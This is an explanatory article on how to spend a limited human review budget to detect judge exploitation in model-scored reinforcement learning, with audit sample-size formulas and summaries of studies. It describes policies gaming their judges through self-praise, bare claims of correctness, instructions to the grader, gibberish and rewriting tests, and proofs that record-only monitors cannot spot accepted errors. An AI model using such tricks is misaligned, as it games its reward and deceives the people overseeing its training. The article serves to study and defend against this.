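# Allocating a Limited Human Review Budget Across Model-Judged Training Loops

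## What does human review add to a training loop scored by a model?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of language-model training in which a model produces answers, something scores them, and an optimiser makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. No such program exists for a summary, a short story or medical advice. People cannot read everything a training run produces either. For example, 500 training steps with 64 prompts each and eight answers per prompt produce 256,000 texts. Developers therefore use a second language model to score the answers, and people check, at most, a small sample of its work. Someone then has to decide which outputs to sample, how many, how often, and what to do with the reviewers'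 verdicts.

The *policy* is the model being trained, and a *rollout* is an answer sampled from it during training. The *judge* is the model whose score serves as the reward. In an *audit*, a more trustworthy source, normally a person, checks one judged rollout and gives its own verdict. The *audit rate* is the fraction of rollouts that are audited. Experiments rarely use human reviewers. Most use a *strong verifier* instead, a more expensive and more reliable automated check that, unlike a person, is not affected by fatigue or a confident tone.

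### One turn of the loop

A turn begins with a prompt. The policy produces several rollouts for it, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm converts the scores into *advantages*. An advantage measures how far a rollout's reward lies above or below that of its group, and it sets how strongly the update reinforces that rollout. One common algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced and used for its R1 reasoning model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the GRPO advantage of rollout *i* in a group of *G* as

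A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where *r* is the reward and std the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and at zero the update leaves it alone. The updated policy then takes the next prompts.

Suppose a judge model scores a group of four rollouts on a health question from 0 to 1 (the numbers here are invented). On merit, rollouts A to D deserve 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. But rollout D ends with a sentence about how complete and careful it is, and the judge wrongly adds 0.5 points for such sentences.

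| Rollout | Score on merit | Advantage on merit | Judge's score | Advantage in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1.41 | 0.4 | −0.99 |
| B | 0.6 | +1.41 | 0.6 | −0.11 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.55 |
| D, with self-praise | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.65 |

(Software that divides by three instead of four inside the standard deviation gets slightly smaller numbers with the same signs.)

The judge scored B correctly, and B is the best of the four answers, but the update now makes B less likely because one false score has shifted the advantages of the whole group. A reviewer who audited only A, B or C would find nothing wrong.

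Small errors in the judge's scores can do as much damage as large ones. If three rollouts score 0.50 and a quirk of the judge gives the fourth 0.52, the fourth gets an advantage of about +1.7. It would get the same advantage if the quirk had added half a point, because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation. Lambert notes that this division gives extra weight to groups with little variation, and some variants of GRPO drop it for that reason.

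The form of reward hacking that matters in these loops is *judge exploitation*, in which the policy earns reward from the judge's errors instead of by doing the task better. A common example is self-praise that raises a score. An *exploit* is a single rollout that the judge rewards but a correct reviewer would reject, and the *exploit share* is the fraction of a stated set of rollouts that are exploits.

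Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and noise. Exploitation is under way when the average bias rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls. Only the sum is visible in an ordinary run, so they planted a bias themselves. A 27-billion-parameter judge graded answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and a second copy of it added 0.5 to the score whenever it detected self-praise. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to exploit the bonus. Its score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the plain judge, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The plain judge, itself a model, served as the measure of true quality.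 Human review was limited to one step, in which five of the authors checked, blinded, whether the self-praise and other planted shortcuts were visible around the steps where exploitation seemed to begin.

### When models write the tasks or compete

In self-play, the policy generates its own exercises or plays against a copy of itself, and a judge scores the results. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one 3-billion-parameter model as a Proposer that writes questions, a Solver that answers them, and a Judge that rates both the questions and the answers. The Proposer's reward is the average of the Judge's quality rating, a formatting score, and a difficulty score equal to one minus the Solver's average mark. The Solver's reward is half the Judge's mark and half formatting. The Judge's reward depends only on whether its output contains exactly one readable score, so nothing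 in the loop rewards it for accurate ratings. Because all three roles share the same parameters, every update also changes the Judge.

The model improved by 4.54% on average across benchmarks, so such a loop can work at this scale. But it has more ways to go wrong than a loop with fixed prompts. The Proposer earns the same reward for a question on which the Judge wrongly fails good answers as for one that is truly hard. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has a similar structure, in which one model writes the queries, samples a group of answers to each, and receives advantages in both roles. In *SCOPE* (2026), a Challenger writes tasks about a source document and a fixed judge scores the answers. When the judge did not screen the tasks first, the Challenger drifted into generic tasks unrelated to the document. Reviewers of a self-play loop therefore need to audit the tasks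 as well as the answers.

Training a critic to compete with the generator can help the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker, frozen Gemini model as the judge. A generator writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and the judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the generator, for example, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Without a critic, reward rose while accuracy, measured against an answer key, fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. However, the critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all prompts because the judge favoured long text.

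Kenton and colleagues also point out that accuracy in the runs without a critic peaked and then declined, and that nobody can tell where the peak was without an answer key. A developer who relies on the judge's scores would keep training past the peak.

### Why the training record cannot expose accepted errors

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics in a self-play loop, where the model judged its own answers and learned to prefer the ones it accepted. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but a held-out answer key, used as the auditor, put its accuracy at about 20% throughout. Accuracy was low partly because the answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, and when reasoning was allowed, the gap shrank to around 10 percentage points. The pass rate alone would not distinguish the first run from a successful one.

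*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that reading the log more carefully does not solve this in general. The paper studies training on the verdicts of an automated checker that accepts or rejects each answer, such as a model judge with a pass mark. It defines the training record broadly, to include every prompt, rollout and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step.

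A monitor that works only from the training record cannot tell whether the rollouts the judge accepts are correct. Suppose training runs in two worlds with the same judge, starting parameters and random seed, but some accepted rollouts are wrong in one world and all are correct in the other. At each step, the policy receives the same prompt and produces the same rollout in both worlds. The judge returns the same verdict, because the verdict depends on the text and not on whether the rollout is correct, so the optimiser makes the same update. The two records therefore stay identical however long training runs, and the monitor must raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither. Its detection rate when some accepted rollouts are wrong equals its false-alarm rate when all of them are correct.

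Knowing that exploits exist does not help the monitor find them. For this case, the proof compares two worlds that both contain exploits and produce the same record, but every accepted rollout has opposite labels in the two worlds. Any label the monitor gives an accepted rollout is therefore right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error probabilities in the two worlds add up to one, so at least one of them is a half or more, and the monitor can guarantee no better accuracy than a coin toss.

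The mirror image also rules out steering training from the record alone. Moya and colleagues use *selective control* to mean lowering the probability of exploits without lowering that of correct answers. An update that suppresses exploits in one world suppresses correct answers in its mirror image, and the controller cannot distinguish the two worlds. The same problem applies to the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits how far the policy moves but does not affect whether it moves towards correct answers or exploits.

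They also ran a small experiment in which a model with half a billion parameters had to replace digits in a sequence by given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that, if followed, would pass the checker but fail the task. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, so about 98% of accepted answers were exploits. An exact automated check, rather than human reviewers, determined which answers were correct. Because the task was built to be exploitable and the model's earlier fine-tuning had included exploits, the result shows how inaccurate a model can be while its reward looks good, but not how often this happens.

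The proof assumes that the judge stays fixed, that it accepts every correct answer (no false negatives), and that the record contains no information about correctness beyond the judge's verdicts. The monitor still fails without the assumption about false negatives, because the wider set of possible worlds still includes the pairs in the proof. The theorem as stated doesn't cover a judge that changes during training. The induction would seem to hold if developers retrained the judge from the record alone, though the paper does not claim this.

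The proof depends mostly on the assumption about outside knowledge, which often fails for real monitors. Anyone who knows that a sentence of self-praise adds nothing to medical advice can already exclude some of the worlds in the proof. So can a language model that reads the rollouts, because it brings knowledge from its own training. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they rule out only a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, and that a monitor may do well on a particular task. But the record contains no information about correctness, so a monitor without outside knowledge can't get any from it. This rules out several cheap substitutes for review, including reward curves, gradient statistics and further verdicts from the same judge.

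Adding other judges still leaves many wrong answers undetected. Zhou re-scored the trained policy's wrong answers with three judges from different model families, and 55% of those answers got past all three. Making the judge commit to its own solution before it used the candidate answer reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, without any human involvement. This worked because the judge could solve these school problems itself and rarely got them wrong. Human review is worth its cost where the judge cannot do the task itself, or where no affordable check can, because a person may then be the only source of information about correctness that is independent of the judge.

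### What an audit label is for

Each audit rules out every possible labeling of the rollouts that disagrees with the reviewer's label for the audited one. Different uses of the labels favor auditing different rollouts, so the choice of which to audit depends on what the developers need the labels for.

One use is to estimate the judge's error. Write *a* for the policy's true accuracy. Zhou shows that the judge's pass rate exceeds *a* by

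(1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − a × (share of correct answers rejected)

If the model being trained answers 20% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones overstates its accuracy by 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.71. Because the overstatement depends on both error rates, reviewers have to see rejected rollouts as well as accepted ones. Every rollout also needs a known chance of selection so that the reviewed sample can be used to estimate the error rates across all rollouts.

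Using human review as an alarm takes much less auditing, because a single confirmed exploit can be reason enough to stop the run and investigate. The best rollouts to audit for this purpose are recent ones from the groups where exploits are most common. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rollouts are exploits and 40 of them are among the 100 highest scores. Auditing 50 of those 100 at random will find 20 exploits on average, while auditing 50 from the whole batch at random will find two or three. But the 40% hit rate doesn't directly measure the exploit share of the whole batch, which is 5%. A developer who confused the two would overestimate the batch's exploit share by a factor of eight.

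Audit labels can also correct the reward, in which case an audit's value depends on how strongly the false score it corrects would move the policy. In the group of four above, an audit that puts D's score back to 0.5 restores all four advantages to their proper values, while audits of the other three change nothing. Moya and colleagues, who use audit labels to correct the policy update, point out that estimating the right correction from a sample requires every accepted rollout to have a known, non-zero chance of audit, which an alarm does not require. Each exploit found is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a very small chance produces a very large weight and a noisy estimate. Auditing only suspicious rollouts can therefore work well for an alarm but leave unsuspected exploits out of the correction.

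Developers can choose rollouts for human review in three basic ways. Random sampling gives every rollout the same chance of review. Sampling by uncertainty or disagreement picks rollouts on which one judge's repeated votes split or several judges differ. Sampling by high score picks the rollouts the judge rewarded most, on the reasoning that exploits spread through training only if they score well.

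## How does a policy come to exploit its judge, and how fast does it spread?

Training reinforces only what the policy writes, so an exploit can't spread until the policy produces it, however highly the judge would score it. An absurd answer that the judge would always accept therefore does no harm if the policy never writes it, while a milder flaw can ruin a run if the policy hits it in every batch.

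Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, came across a case that judge accuracy alone can't explain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, with a rule-based checker that passed the answers it rejected to a small judge model for a second opinion. In one run the judge was an off-the-shelf model, and in another it was the same model after fine-tuning on grading. The fine-tuned judge did better on a fixed test set, where it recognised 62% of correct answers instead of 49% and a larger share of its acceptances were right. Yet after about 450 training iterations the policy was earning reward from it with single symbols and long stretches of gibberish, and the run collapsed. The off-the-shelf judge accepted lone symbols in 24% of direct tests, but the policy never exploited it. (GPT-4o acted as the reviewer here, and its labels closely matched those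 of two human annotators on 1,000 examples.)

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain such cases by a pattern's *exposure*, the number of times it can expect to earn reward in one step at the start of training:

exposure = N × p × FPR

*N* is the number of rollouts per step. The *propensity*, *p*, is the share of the starting policy's rollouts that show the pattern. FPR is the judge's *false-positive rate*, here the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as a correct answer. If a step has 256 rollouts, 2% of them show the pattern, and the judge accepts half of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56.

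They hypothesized that the pattern with the highest exposure reaches *onset* first. Onset is the training step at which exploitation has measurably begun, by a stated threshold. Their threshold was a rise of five percentage points, at two evaluations in a row, in the share of test outputs that showed the pattern, were wrong and got past the judge. They tracked 14 kinds of pattern, including lone symbols, random characters, bare claims that the answer is correct and instructions to the grader. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A rule-based answer checker, hidden from the policy, stood in for a human reviewer and agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses.

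Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the original policy matched any of the 14 patterns, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns through fine-tuning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the data, so that every pattern appeared at every percentage and its frequency did not depend on how often the judges accepted it.

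Developers can plant such patterns by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to an arithmetic puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the ones that passed the tests. About 1.2% of those had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. When the researchers first fine-tuned the resistant models on the o4-mini solutions, several began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two ended with cheating rates above 96%. One 8-billion-parameter model never began cheating. In smaller models, cheating began earlier when a higher share of the fine-tuning examples contained it. The reward in these runs came from a test program rather than a judge model, and an exact arithmetic check reviewed the solutions.

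### Which flaw comes first

Lyu and colleagues carried out 36 main training runs of 300 GRPO steps each, against seven judges with 0.5 billion to 35 billion parameters. Exploitation began in 12 of them. The first pattern to reach onset had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest propensity in two. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

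Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting which patterns the policy exploits at all. Given a random exploited pattern and a random unexploited one from the 24 runs of the core experiment, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone. Testing the judge by itself is therefore a decent way to find dangerous flaws, but it often ranks them in the wrong order. The judge's overall accuracy ranked the exploited pattern higher only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than chance.

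The two judges from Huang and colleagues' experiment were among the seven. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the common patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while its off-the-shelf parent accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, with the same starting policies, the policy came to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the parent in one of three. Of the parent's three runs, only that one had a pattern whose exposure passed 1.92, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in any main run.

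Six further runs give the cleanest test. In each, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure favoured one pattern while one of exposure's two factors favoured the other. The numbers below are from one of these runs before training.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's rollouts | Judge's false-positive rate | Exposure |
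|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Promise of a proof that never comes | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

The worse of the judge's two flaws was accepting empty promises of a proof, which it did nine times in ten. But only about 1.5 of the 256 rollouts in a step contained such a promise, compared with 5.5 that claimed authority, so claims of authority earned more than twice as many rewards. Claims of authority reached onset at step 60, while promises of proof faded from the policy's outputs and never reached it. A developer who had tested only the judge would have worked on the wrong flaw. In all six of these runs, the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to be exploited.

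It does not predict which pattern takes over next. In a second run with the same pair and a different random seed, claims of authority reached onset at step 50, but promises of proof followed at step 70 and had replaced them by the end. This happens because, under the advantage formula, a pattern gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than the average rollout in its group. Early on, that average is low and the more frequent pattern earns most of the rewards. Once claims of authority fill most of the group, the average climbs towards their acceptance rate of 61%, and only a pattern with a higher rate can gain. A pattern's false-positive rate therefore matters more for later takeovers, provided the policy still produces the pattern.

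Removing one flaw also did little to delay exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, the policy still exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and it exploited a different one instead, with onset only 10 and 20 steps later. Exposure had correctly identified the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs.

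### Why exploitation took hold only on hard problems

All 12 main runs that showed exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, showed exploitation. Some patterns in the easy runs stayed flat despite exposures as high as 9.4.

When the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight rollouts, each accepted one receives an advantage of

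√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts one of eight rollouts, that rollout gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of the six gets about 0.5. In the first ten steps, the exploitable judges accepted around a fifth of rollouts on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit moved the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one. On easy problems, an exploit also competes with many correct answers. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time has a negative average advantage in a group where it accepts 64% of all rollouts.

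In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, exploitation appeared only on the hard problems, and no pair showed it only on the easy ones. The formula predicts a gap in this direction, but the hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

Other training choices also affect onset, which *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines as the step where half of all rollouts cheat. The paper analysed 325 runs on programming problems in which automated tests gave the reward and a fuller set of tests helped identify the cheating. Some policies that cheated more before training reached onset later than policies that cheated less, and onset differed even between runs with identical settings. Prompt order, learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt all shifted onset. More rollouts per prompt could make it earlier, as the *N* in the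 exposure formula would suggest. Ordering the problems from easy to hard, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering groups the hard problems into a late stretch of training, where few correct answers compete with the exploits. With four prompt orders that they selected by simulation, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard ones. Exposure is therefore better for ranking the flaws within one planned run than for comparing onset across runs with different settings.

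### From first rewards to takeover

Before onset, each exploited pattern in Lyu and colleagues' main runs had already collected between 234 and 804 rewards. If onset takes a roughly fixed number of rewards, the time to reach it should fall in proportion to exposure, and it nearly did. Their fitted curve is

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

which puts onset near step 140 for an exposure of 2 and near step 70 for an exposure of 4. The scatter around the curve is wide. For an exposure of 3.3, the 90% range runs from step 44 to step 153. In the six runs with two planted patterns, onset came at only 62% to 73% of the predicted step, because the winning patterns multiplied faster than in the main runs. Still, several hundred rewarded exploits before onset give an auditor several hundred chances to catch one.

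Those exploits replaced the whole answer with a trick. Subtler ones, which add a rewarded feature to a real answer, can take much longer to emerge. Wang and colleagues' self-praise bonus was one of four in their testbed, CHERRL. The other three, also worth 0.5 points each, rewarded certain words (lexical), a warm closing tone and a fixed three-part format. The researchers planted one bonus per run and trained the same policy, Qwen3-4B, on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, which made eight settings. They defined onset as the point when the bonus had noticeably raised the average score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs. A copy of the judge without the bonus provided the reference score.

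| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Format | not reported | none |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | not reported | none |

Wang and colleagues explain the spread in onset by the odds ratio, which compares how often the feature appears in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. In an invented example, 20 of 100 good answers and 30 of 100 bad ones contain self-praise. The odds are 20/80 = 0.25 among the good answers and 30/70 = 0.43 among the bad, so the ratio is 0.58. When the ratio is above one, training that rewards good answers also reinforces the feature. When it is below one, the feature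 tends to come with a lower score on merit, which cancels part of the bonus, so the policy takes longer to settle on it.

Within each task, a lower odds ratio went with a later onset. But each task has only three onsets, and two sets of three would both fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 36. Wang and colleagues also reran two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the relationship held, but their numbers don't really support that. At both bonus sizes, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench, yet its onset came about 190 steps later. This doesn't refute the account either, because the two settings use different tasks.

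The odds ratio also leaves out how common the feature is, which is central to exposure. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains why two settings showed no exploitation, since warm closings are unusual in instruction-following tasks and rigid formats are unusual in medical advice. They did not train longer in those settings to see whether exploitation would eventually appear.

Exploitation usually spread fast after onset. In five of the six settings where it occurred, the share of outputs with the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The lexical bias on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% of measured outputs in 18 steps. Doubling the bonus moved its onset from step 91 to step 70 but hardly changed how fast it spread. The format bias was the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When asked for each feature, the untrained policy produced the format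 66% of the time and the other three features at least 95% of the time. An exploit that the policy produces less reliably when asked seems to spread more slowly, even when the reward is as large. A review schedule that catches the format bias in time could therefore miss most of the lexical bias's rise.

When a judge's errors are natural rather than planted, exploitation may have no clear onset. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with ordinary judges. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models reviewed the rubric criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. A credit counted as wrong if all three rejected it, and each criterion was weighted by its importance. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the wrong share of new credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical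 questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so a large part of what the policy was learning was already wrong at the first measurement. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. In medical runs with the weaker judge and 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, the share rose as it had with the smaller policy, which is some evidence that the problem isn't confined to very small models.

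### Auditing the judge before training

Developers can measure both factors of exposure before the first training step, so it makes sense to use some human labels at that stage. Measuring them for known tricks takes almost no human reading. Lyu and colleagues gave the judge wrong answers of each kind on 471 problems, so any acceptance was an error. They also used simple detectors to count the patterns in 4,000 samples from the starting policy, which amount to about 5% of the rollouts in one run.

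People are needed to find errors nobody has listed in advance. They can sample the starting policy's answers to the training prompts, read the ones the judge accepts, mark those that are wrong, and group them by the kind of mistake the judge made. The exposure of each kind is its frequency among all sampled rollouts times the number of rollouts per step. In the main runs, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation was 1.92, which corresponds to 0.75% of rollouts, or three in a sample of 400. The judges accepted about a fifth of rollouts on hard problems, so reviewers would need to read about 80 answers to see those three. Hard prompts are better to sample from because exploits that succeed there receive larger advantages.

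Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that such labels stay useful for a while. The judges' errors in their runs were of three kinds, about equally common: giving credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for something the answer never stated, or for being on topic without making the required claim. The mix barely changed during training, even as the number of errors grew, and it was nearly the same for the weak and the strong judge. A list of error types written before training would probably still have described the exploits at the end.

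Labels collected before training can also help to choose the judge. On the starting policy's own answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, judged by the panel's majority vote, against 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. During training, the weaker judge made about seven times as many wrong credits. This compares only two judges, and the reviewers were models, but the policy's own answers were the right material to test on. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge looked better than the model it was tuned from on a test set of ordinary answers, which contained too little of what the policy would later exploit.

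An audit before training covers only the policy at that point. Any sample small enough for people to read would have missed the 19 natural patterns in 174,760 answers, and a longer run or a larger model might give such rare patterns time to grow. Lyu and colleagues' predictions are also limited to which of 14 already known patterns comes first. The promises of proof that came to dominate one of their runs had an exposure of only 0.89 before training, less than half that of any first exploit in the main runs. Reviewers working down a list made at step 0 would have had little reason to look for them, so part of the budget has to go to rollouts from the run itself.

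## How many random spot checks does it take to find exploitation?

The simplest way to check a run in progress is to draw rollouts at random and have people read them. How many they need to read depends on whether the goal is to find an exploit or to measure the judge's average error.

### The chance of finding at least one exploit

Suppose that a fraction *q* of the rollouts are exploits, and that a reviewer who sees an exploit recognises it with probability *s*, the *reviewer sensitivity*. An audit then uncovers an exploit with probability *qs*, because the draw has to hit one and the reviewer has to notice it. A single audit fails with probability 1 − *qs*, and if the audits are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *qs*)^*n*. So

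chance of finding at least one exploit = 1 − (1 − qs)^n

For a 95% chance, this gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − qs), rounded up.

| Exploit share | Audits if reviewers recognise every exploit | Audits if they recognise 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 24 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The number of audits needed is almost inversely proportional to the exploit share, and a reviewer who misses exploits raises it just as a rarer exploit would. Veterinarians face the same problem when they test a herd for disease, and the European Food Safety Authority uses the same formula for foot-and-mouth disease in its *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures*. *Prevalence and distribution of Taenia solium cysticercosis in naturally infected pigs*, a survey of slaughtered pigs in Punjab, assumed that inspection recognised only 38% of infected animals. It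 therefore needed 393 pigs for a 95% chance of detecting the parasite at 2% prevalence, compared with 149 if inspection had been perfect.

Early in training, exploit shares can be near the bottom of the table. In the run by Lyu and colleagues where claims of authority reached onset at step 60, the judge accepted such claims in only about 1.3% of rollouts at the start. Reviewers would need about 230 random audits for a 95% chance of finding one, nearly as many as the 256 rollouts in a step. But reviewers who only want to find an exploit can skip the rollouts that the judge rejected. If the judge accepts a fifth of all rollouts, exploits make up 6.5% of the accepted ones, and 45 random audits are enough.

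The formula also assumes that the audits are independent. Rollouts from the same prompt may not be, since a prompt on which the judge accepts a trick can produce several exploits while other prompts produce none. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the usual correction for animals from the same herd, which is to multiply the sample size by a *design effect*:

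design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

*b* is the number of animals sampled per herd, and ρ is the correlation between animals in the same herd. If reviewers read all eight rollouts for each prompt and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.4 and the number of audits needed rises from 59 to 142. Reading one rollout per prompt keeps it at 59.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose reviewers with perfect sensitivity read 300 random rollouts and find no exploits. If the exploit share were 1%, they would find three on average, and the chance of finding none would be only about 5%. A larger share would make a clean sample less likely. This is the *rule of three*: when *n* audits find nothing, the upper 95% confidence limit on the exploit share is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no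 complications in a series of more than 30 operations. If reviewers have sensitivity *s*, the limit is 3/(*ns*), so 300 clean audits at a sensitivity of 0.6 give a limit of about 1.7%.

Exploitation can still do harm when its share is below the limit. In a run of 256,000 rollouts, a 1% share means 2,560 exploits. In one of Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploitation took hold from a starting share of 0.75%. Ruling out a share that high would take about 400 clean audits.

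A clean sample also can't rule out exploits that reviewers can't recognise. A sensitivity of 0.6 could mean that reviewers catch every kind of exploit 60% of the time, or that they always catch some kinds and never catch others. The detection formula gives the same answer in both cases because it only calculates the chance of finding at least one exploit. But in the second case, no number of audits would uncover the exploits that fool both the reviewers and the judge. Developers therefore need to measure sensitivity separately for each kind of exploit they can think of. The limit also applies only to the training steps sampled, and since every update changes the policy, developers have to repeat the check.

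Finding an exploit doesn't show that the share is high, as EFSA points out in *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*. Fifty-nine audits have a 95% chance of finding an exploit when the share is 5%, but they still have a 45% chance when it is 1%. Reviewers can also make false accusations, which the detection formula ignores. EFSA's foot-and-mouth opinion gives the probability that a positive result is correct as

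qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

where *f* is the fraction of healthy animals, or here of legitimate rollouts, that the check wrongly flags. If 1% of rollouts are exploits and reviewers catch 90% of them but also flag 2% of the legitimate ones, only 31% of the flagged rollouts are exploits. A second reviewer should confirm a finding before anyone stops a run because of it.

### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

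The detection formula does not include the number of rollouts in the run. That number matters slightly when the batch is small, because reviewers do not read the same rollout twice, so each legitimate one they rule out makes the next slightly more likely to be an exploit. A 95% chance of finding at least one exploit takes 56 audits in a batch of 500 rollouts with 25 exploits, and 59 in a run of 256,000 with the same 5% share.

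An audit rate of 1% would mean five audits for the batch of 500, with a 23% chance of finding an exploit. For the run of 256,000, it would mean 2,560 audits, 43 times as many as the job requires. (Those extra audits could detect a share of about 0.12%, but a developer who wants that should choose it deliberately and apply it to small runs as well.)

Election officials have had the same argument about hand counts of paper ballots. In *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing*, McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues (2007) compared hand-counting 60 randomly chosen precincts with hand-counting 10% of precincts, assuming that 8% of all precincts contain errors. Counting 60 gave at least a 99% chance of finding an error, regardless of the total number of precincts. The 10% rule gave less than a 60% chance in a district with 100 precincts. In a district with 1,000, it required counting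 100 precincts but was hardly more likely to find an error than counting 60. McCarthy and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size from the smallest number of bad precincts that could change the result. A developer can likewise decide what exploit share would be harmful enough to act on and calculate the sample size from that.

### Correcting the judge's average score

A random sample can also show how far the judge's average score is from the one people would have given. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For an average, it is the same as an older method from survey sampling called the difference estimator. The judge scores all *N* rollouts, people score a random *n* of them on the same scale, and

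corrected average = judge's average + average of (human score − judge's score)

where the second average covers only the audited rollouts. The 95% confidence interval is

corrected average ± 1.96 × √(SD_diff² / n + SD_judge² / N)

SD_diff is the standard deviation of the differences between human and judge, and SD_judge is that of the judge's scores.

Suppose the judge's average over 20,000 rollouts is 0.80. In 200 audits, people score the rollouts 0.08 lower than the judge on average, so the corrected average is 0.72. If the differences and the judge's scores both have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09/200 + 0.09/20,000) ≈ 0.042. The interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.76, well below the judge's average. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 audits, so having the judge score more rollouts would barely narrow the interval.

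This shows that the judge is too generous, but it may have been equally generous before training. Only a rise in the bias would point to exploitation, so developers need to compare samples from at least two points in the run. With 200 audits at each point and the same standard deviation, the margin of error on the change in bias is about 0.059. An increase from 0.02 to 0.08 would only just exceed it.

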